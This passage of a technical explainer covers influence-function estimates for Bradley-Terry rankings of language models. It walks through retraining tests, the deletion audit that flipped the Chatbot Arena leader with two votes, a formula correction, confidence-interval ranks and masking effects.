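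The share depended strongly on what they had removed. It reached 86% for quantifiers in sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", although a simple keyword search found relevant sentences for these every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly related, such as those that mentioned Paris but not France when the question was about the capital of France. K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar, which uses gradient outer products, did best on facts. Gradient similarity was weakest overall.

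This supports, at a much larger scale, Hong and colleagues' finding that curvature matters. It doesn't test the size of the estimates, because Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled every gradient to length 1. They also used only one random seed per setting, so some differences between the paired models may be due to chance.

The studies of preference data have the same gap. Min and colleagues, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether ranking comparisons helped to find bad labels or choose training data. None predicted how much one added comparison would change a particular score difference and then checked the prediction by retraining. An analyst can reasonably use these methods to decide which 100 labels to inspect first, but the studies don't provide comparable support for an estimate that a comparison will raise s_ab by 0.03.

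### Testing a predicted shift by retraining

Anyone who needs to know the size of a shift has to test the influence estimates on the model in question. The main obstacle is random variation between training runs. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that randomness in initialisation and training causes much of the apparent error of influence functions in leave-one-out tests.

Suppose the score difference s_ab has a standard deviation of τ across random seeds. If an analyst trains K models with the new comparison and K without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

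τ × √(2/K).

With τ = 0.1 and a predicted shift of 0.01, it takes K = 800 runs on each side to reduce the standard error to half the shift. Using the same seeds on both sides helps if it makes the paired runs similar. For that, the analyst should also keep the other comparisons in the same order, for instance by including the new comparison in both runs with zero weight in one.

Testing comparisons in groups takes far less compute than testing them one at a time. If 50 comparisons have a predicted combined effect of 0.5, two runs with the group and two without it give a standard error of 0.1. But the group's effect also includes interactions between the comparisons, so a mismatch between the predicted and measured effects doesn't necessarily mean the individual estimates are wrong.

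The test should match the planned retraining. If the engineer plans to continue from the current model, the analyst should continue training it with and without the new comparison, for the same number of steps, and subtract one result from the other. The subtraction removes the effect of unfinished training that both runs share. If the engineer plans to train from scratch, both runs should start from scratch.

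The analyst should then plot the actual shifts against the predicted ones for comparisons with small, medium and large estimates. The slope should be checked as well as the correlation, because the correlation could still be 1 if every prediction were ten times too large. The slope should be close to 1. If it is stable but different from 1, the analyst can multiply the estimates by it, as long as the model, damping and length of training stay the same.

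## Finding the few comparisons that decide a ranking

Publishers of rankings often need to run the influence calculation in reverse, to find out whether an existing ranking depends on a handful of comparisons. Checking every handful would take far too long. One public dataset from Chatbot Arena holds 57,477 comparisons, which form about 1.65 billion pairs, so refitting the model without each pair in turn would take 52 years at one second per fit.

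In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) defined the maximum influence perturbation of a statistical study as the largest change in its result that an analyst can cause by dropping at most a given share of the data. Their shortcut, the approximate maximum influence perturbation (AMIP), estimates this change by adding up the influence functions of single data points. In a trial of small business loans, they found that removing 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

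Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen, Dennis Wei and Tamara Broderick adapted AMIP to Bradley-Terry rankings in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025, revised 2026).

### The audit step by step

A model can leave the top k places only if some model from below overtakes it, and one model overtakes another exactly when their score difference changes sign. The auditor can therefore check the ranking one pair at a time:

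1. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores to all the comparisons.
2. Pair each model in the top k with each model below it, and start with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Compute the influence of every comparison on that pair's score difference, including comparisons between other models.
4. Select the comparisons whose deletion should narrow the gap most, up to a limit such as 1% of the data.
5. Refit the model without them. If the two models have changed places, stop and report the deleted comparisons. Otherwise, move on to the next pair.

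With 50 models and k = 5, there are 5 × 45 = 225 pairs of a top-five model and a lower-ranked one, but the search can stop at the first pair that flips. Huang, Shen and colleagues audited the top place and the top five of a dataset with about 50,000 comparisons in under three minutes on a laptop.

In the earlier three-item example, B beat C in 6 of 10 comparisons and leads by 0.405. To first order, deleting one of B's wins over C narrows the gap by 0.4/2.4 = 0.167. Two deletions narrow it by 0.333, which isn't enough to reverse the ranking, so the auditor deletes three. Summing the three influences puts C ahead by 0.095. Refitting on B's remaining three wins and four losses puts C ahead by 0.288, because each deletion also reduces the curvature that limits how far the gap moves.

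### The influence of a deletion

Deleting a comparison lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so its first-order effect is minus that of adding it again. The audit therefore uses the influence formula derived earlier, in the notation of logistic regression. Let x_n be the row of data for comparison n, with +1 for the first item and −1 for the second. Let y_n be 1 if the first item won and 0 if it lost, and let p_n be the model's predicted probability that it wins. The influence of the comparison's weight w_n on the score of item j is then

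ds_j/dw_n = e_jᵀ (XᵀVX)⁻¹ x_n (y_n − p_n),

where e_j has 1 in j's place and zeros elsewhere. X stacks the rows x_n, and V is a diagonal matrix with entries p_n(1 − p_n), so XᵀVX is the Hessian, here with one score fixed at zero. For the gap between two items, the difference of their two e vectors replaces e_j.

The formula printed in the paper's appendix has an additional factor, p_n(1 − p_n), which the paper credits to Pregibon. That factor doesn't appear in the derivation from the zero-gradient condition or in SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a software manual that sets out Pregibon's deletion diagnostics. The manual's estimate is the inverse Hessian times x_n times (y_n − p_n), divided by 1 minus the leverage, which is the one-step Newton correction. The three-item example confirms that the factor should be left out. Refitting without one of A's seven wins over B lowered s_AB by 0.154,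 close to the 0.143 estimated without the factor. Including the factor, which is 0.21 here, would reduce the estimate to 0.030.

The factor p_n(1 − p_n) may come from the usual algorithm for logistic regression, which repeatedly solves a weighted least-squares problem. In that problem, each data point has weight p_n(1 − p_n) and residual (y_n − p_n) / (p_n(1 − p_n)), so multiplying the two cancels the denominator. If the weight is multiplied by y_n − p_n instead, the factor remains.

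The error would affect the choice of which comparisons to delete. If a model loses a match it had a 95% chance of winning, the residual is 0.95 in size, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match. Multiplying by p_n(1 − p_n) changes these to 0.045 and 0.125, which reverses their order. However, the error can't invalidate a reported flip, because the refit doesn't use the influence formula.

### What the refit can and cannot settle

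If the auditor refits the model without two comparisons and the leader changes, that proves the lead depended on those two comparisons. Errors in the influence estimates can't produce a false alarm, because the auditor uses the estimates only to choose which comparisons to remove. In all nine datasets that Huang, Shen and colleagues audited, the refit confirmed the predicted change of leader.

If the audit finds no flip, the ranking may still be fragile, because the auditor has tried only a few of the possible deletions. If it does find one, a smaller set of deletions might also flip the ranking, so the number deleted is only an upper limit on the number needed. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of missing a fragile result. In a failure without a re-run, the summed influences predict no flip, so the analyst doesn't refit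 the model. In a failure with a re-run, the analyst refits, but the method has selected the wrong data points to drop. By default, the Bradley-Terry audit refits only when the sum predicts a flip, but it has an option to refit every time. Using that option avoids the first kind of failure and adds little computation.

### Two votes out of 57,477

The table shows how many deletions changed the leader in each dataset. Five of the sources are leaderboards for language models. Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena, WebDev Arena and Search Arena collect votes from the public, while MT-Bench uses fixed questions and expert judges, mostly graduate students. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench also have versions judged by a language model. The last column gives the share of 100 trials in which the leader stayed first after the researchers deleted a random 1% of comparisons.

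| Dataset | Comparisons | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of the data | Leader kept after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 100% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 100% |
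| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 100% |
| ATP tennis matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 100% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 100% |

In Chatbot Arena, the two models that changed places were the two GPT-4 previews, successive versions of the same OpenAI model. The top five and top ten were just as easy to change, but changing the top three took 29 deletions. Deleting three of Qwen1.5-72B's wins moved it out of the top five, and deleting one win by Gemini Pro over Mixtral 8x7B moved Gemini Pro out of the top ten.

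The number of deletions needed to change the leader also depends on how the analyst treats ties. In the first version of the paper, Huang, Shen and colleagues discarded ties, which left 39,716 comparisons, and they had to delete nine to change the leader. The revised version follows Chatbot Arena's scoring, which counts a decisive vote as two identical results and a tie as one win for each side.

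### Why upsets decide the order

One of the GPT-4 previews lost both decisive votes to much weaker models, one to Vicuna-13B, ranked 22nd, and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Deleting the two votes moved that preview above the other GPT-4 preview.

The audit selected upsets because they have large residuals in the influence formula. For a preview with many matches, the matrix part of the formula is nearly the same for every opponent, roughly 1 divided by the preview's total edge weight, so the residual largely determines which of its losses matters most. A loss that the model gave a 10% chance has a residual of magnitude 0.9, so deleting it moves the gap 1.8 times as far as deleting a loss in an even match.

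It also explains why, in every Chatbot Arena flip, all the deleted comparisons involved at least one of the two models that changed places. Because the inverse Hessian is symmetric, a pull between c and d moves the gap between a and b exactly as far as the same pull between a and b would move the gap between c and d. In the spring picture, pulling a and b apart moves those two beads a long way and the others only slightly, so the gap between c and d hardly changes. A comparison between c and d therefore has little influence on whether a or b leads.

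The two votes may well have been careless. One user had asked how to package Python code for installation, and the other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang, Shen and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which preferred the GPT-4 preview's answer each time. Vicuna's answer to the first question broke off in the middle of a word. But a model with a 90% chance of winning should still lose one match in ten, so an audit that looks for large residuals will find surprising votes even if every voter was careful. An auditor should treat the selected votes as candidates for inspection, because deleting only the upsets that hurt one model would bias the ranking in its favour.

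### Random and worst-case deletion

Deleting a random 1% of the human votes in Chatbot Arena, about 575 comparisons, usually left the leader in place. Some of the deleted votes had favoured the leader and others its rival, so most of their effects cancelled, whereas the effects of the two votes selected by the audit added together.

The random trials can also be used to estimate how close the two previews' scores were. To first order, when a random share f of the comparisons is deleted, the resulting shift in a score gap has a standard deviation of about √f times the gap's standard error. For f = 1%, that is a tenth of the standard error. If such shifts change the leader in 23% of trials, a normal approximation puts the original gap at about 0.07 standard errors. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted 0.1% instead, the leader stayed first in 97% of trials, which implies a gap of about 0.06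 standard errors. With a gap that small, the data are only slightly better than a coin toss for deciding which preview should rank first.

Random deletion measures something close to ordinary sampling error. Huang, Shen and colleagues worry about a different risk, described in the abstract of a 2026 keynote on the paper. The questions in a leaderboard's data are not a random sample of the tasks that people will later give the models, so a ranking that depends on a few unusual votes may not carry over to those tasks. Unlike standard confidence intervals, the audit doesn't assume that the comparisons are independent draws from one population. But it also attaches no probability to the deletion it finds, so it doesn't show how likely the ranking is to be wrong. Nor does an audit based on deletion measure the threat from deliberately injected votes.

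### Does a near-tie explain the result?

The two-vote result may be harmless. Two nearly equal chatbots will always change places easily, and someone who picks the slightly worse one loses very little.

Huang, Shen and colleagues agree that narrow margins drive the fragility. When they removed every match involving the second-placed model and repeated the audit, changing the leader took 38 deletions. After they removed all matches involving the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. They consider the ranking fragile in both cases, since even 63 deletions are only about 0.1% of the original 57,477 comparisons.

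These percentages look more alarming than they should because most comparisons in the denominator have almost no influence on the pair in question. If the two models appeared in 5,000 comparisons between them, 63 deletions would be 1.3% of the relevant data. The denominator also includes the matches the researchers had already removed.

Suppose models a and b have met only each other, m times, and a has won a fraction q of the matches. Deleting a's surplus of wins, (2q − 1) × m, brings the two level. Erasing a lead of 55% to 45% therefore means deleting 10% of the matches, however many there are. In slides for a 2026 conference, Huang, Shen and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from earlier work that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. By that rule, a's lead would be questionable if its win rate were below about 50.5%.

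Statistical significance is a different standard from the 1% rule. The surplus of wins between two equal models has a standard deviation of √m, so erasing a lead of two standard deviations takes 2√m deletions. With 10,000 matches, this is 200 deletions, or 2%, but with a million it is only 2,000, or 0.2%. With enough data, a lead can therefore be statistically significant and still fail the 1% rule. The rule correctly identifies such a lead as small, even though there is little doubt about which model is ahead.

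The objection therefore holds for the most striking number. Two deletions were enough because the two previews were practically tied, and a reader who knew that would learn little more from the audit. The objection is weaker when applied to how people use leaderboards. MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) points out that companies rely on them to narrow down a choice among hundreds of models. A bare list of ranks doesn't show which models are tied.

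Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust than Chatbot Arena because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. The margins between the leading models also complicate this comparison. In the data without ties, the MT-Bench leader had won 63% of its matches against the runner-up, compared with 55% for the Chatbot Arena leader. Better judging may have produced the wider margin, or the two leading models in MT-Bench may have differed more. Testing the explanation would require experts and members of the public to judge the same models on the same questions.

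### Ranks based on confidence intervals

All of these datasets are historical. The two GPT-4 previews date from November 2023 and January 2024, so the two-vote result comes from old votes and doesn't show how fragile the current leaderboard is.

By late 2025 the live leaderboard, LMArena, also published ranks that allowed for uncertainty. It computed a confidence interval for each model's score by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scores many times on random resamples of the votes. A model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. Several models could share first place, as two practically tied previews normally would.

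Huang, Shen and colleagues repeated the audit with these ranks and counted a change whenever a model joined or left the group in first place. Changing the group took 29 deletions instead of 2 for the human votes in Chatbot Arena, 125 instead of 28 for Vision Arena, and 160 instead of 18 for WebDev Arena. The numbers for MT-Bench stayed the same, but the number for Search Arena fell from 61 to 25. Another model can join the group as soon as its interval touches the leader's, without overtaking the leader.

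Interval ranks avoid the weakest claim, that one of two tied models is better, but they depend on whether the models' intervals overlap. When two intervals only just overlap or only just miss, deleting a few votes can change the ranks. The 29 deletions, about 0.05% of the votes, change which models share first place, a smaller change than replacing the leader.

### Masking

The audit adds up influences that it computed one at a time, so it can miss a fragile ranking because of what statisticians call masking. Two comparisons may support the same conclusion so firmly that deleting either one changes little, while deleting both overturns it.

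Suppose people grade comparisons on a Gaussian scale with variance 1, and the model has no prior. Two direct comparisons each put a ahead of b by 1, while a chain of ten comparisons, running from a to b through nine other items, adds up to a lead of 1 for b. The chain has a resistance of 10 and each direct comparison has a resistance of 1, so the direct comparisons outweigh the chain and the fitted scores put a ahead of b by 0.905.

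| Deletion | First-order estimate of a's lead | Sum of one-step Newton estimates | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct comparison | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Both direct comparisons | 0.814 | 0.732 | −1 |

Both direct comparisons have small residuals because each agrees closely with the fit they jointly produced. Deleting one leaves the other to maintain the gap, but deleting both leaves only the chain, which puts b ahead by 1. The Newton correction is exact for a single deletion here, but the sum of two corrected estimates still misses the flip. An auditor who trusted either the corrected or the uncorrected sum would call the ranking robust, although refitting without both comparisons would reveal the change.

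Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out the size of this effect for linear regression. If c identical data points each have leverage h, deleting all of them has

c × (1 − h) / (1 − c × h)

times the effect of deleting one. In the example, c = 2 and h = 0.476, so deleting both comparisons has 22 times the effect of deleting one. The ratio grows without limit as c × h approaches 1, the point at which the group alone determines the result. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which deleting two data points has less effect than deleting only one of them, even though each deletion on its own moves the result in the desired direction. A list of the individually most influential points can therefore include some that work against the others.

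Refitting doesn't help if the method selects the wrong group. Huang, Burt and colleagues generated 1,000 data points with a downward trend and added ten distant points, which gave the fitted line a slope of 0.52. Removing those ten changes the slope to −0.99. They then allowed ten deletions and tested two methods, one that sums influences and one that sums the exact effects of single deletions. Both selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and the slope stayed positive after a refit.

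The usual remedy is to delete the most influential data point, refit the model, recompute every influence and repeat. In the example with the chain, a's lead after the first deletion is 0.818, and the remaining direct comparison has a leverage of 0.909. The Newton estimate is that deleting this comparison would lower a's lead by 1.82, which correctly predicts that b will move ahead. The plain influence function still gives a fall of only 0.17, so the stepwise method works best with Newton estimates.

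In Huang, Burt and colleagues' tests, the stepwise method with exact single deletions was the only one that never failed. However, researchers have constructed artificial datasets on which it fails, and Hu and colleagues describe it as only a partial solution. Both groups developed their theory for linear regression, although Hu and colleagues also found that recomputing the influences helped in classification tasks and neural networks.

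Stepwise deletion requires refitting the model after every deletion, so searching 1% of Chatbot Arena takes up to 575 refits. That many refits is practical for a model with one score per chatbot. Huang, Shen and colleagues didn't pursue it because a single confirmed flip was enough to show that a ranking was fragile. A stepwise search could still find smaller sets for the datasets that looked more robust, such as fewer than 92 deletions for MT-Bench.
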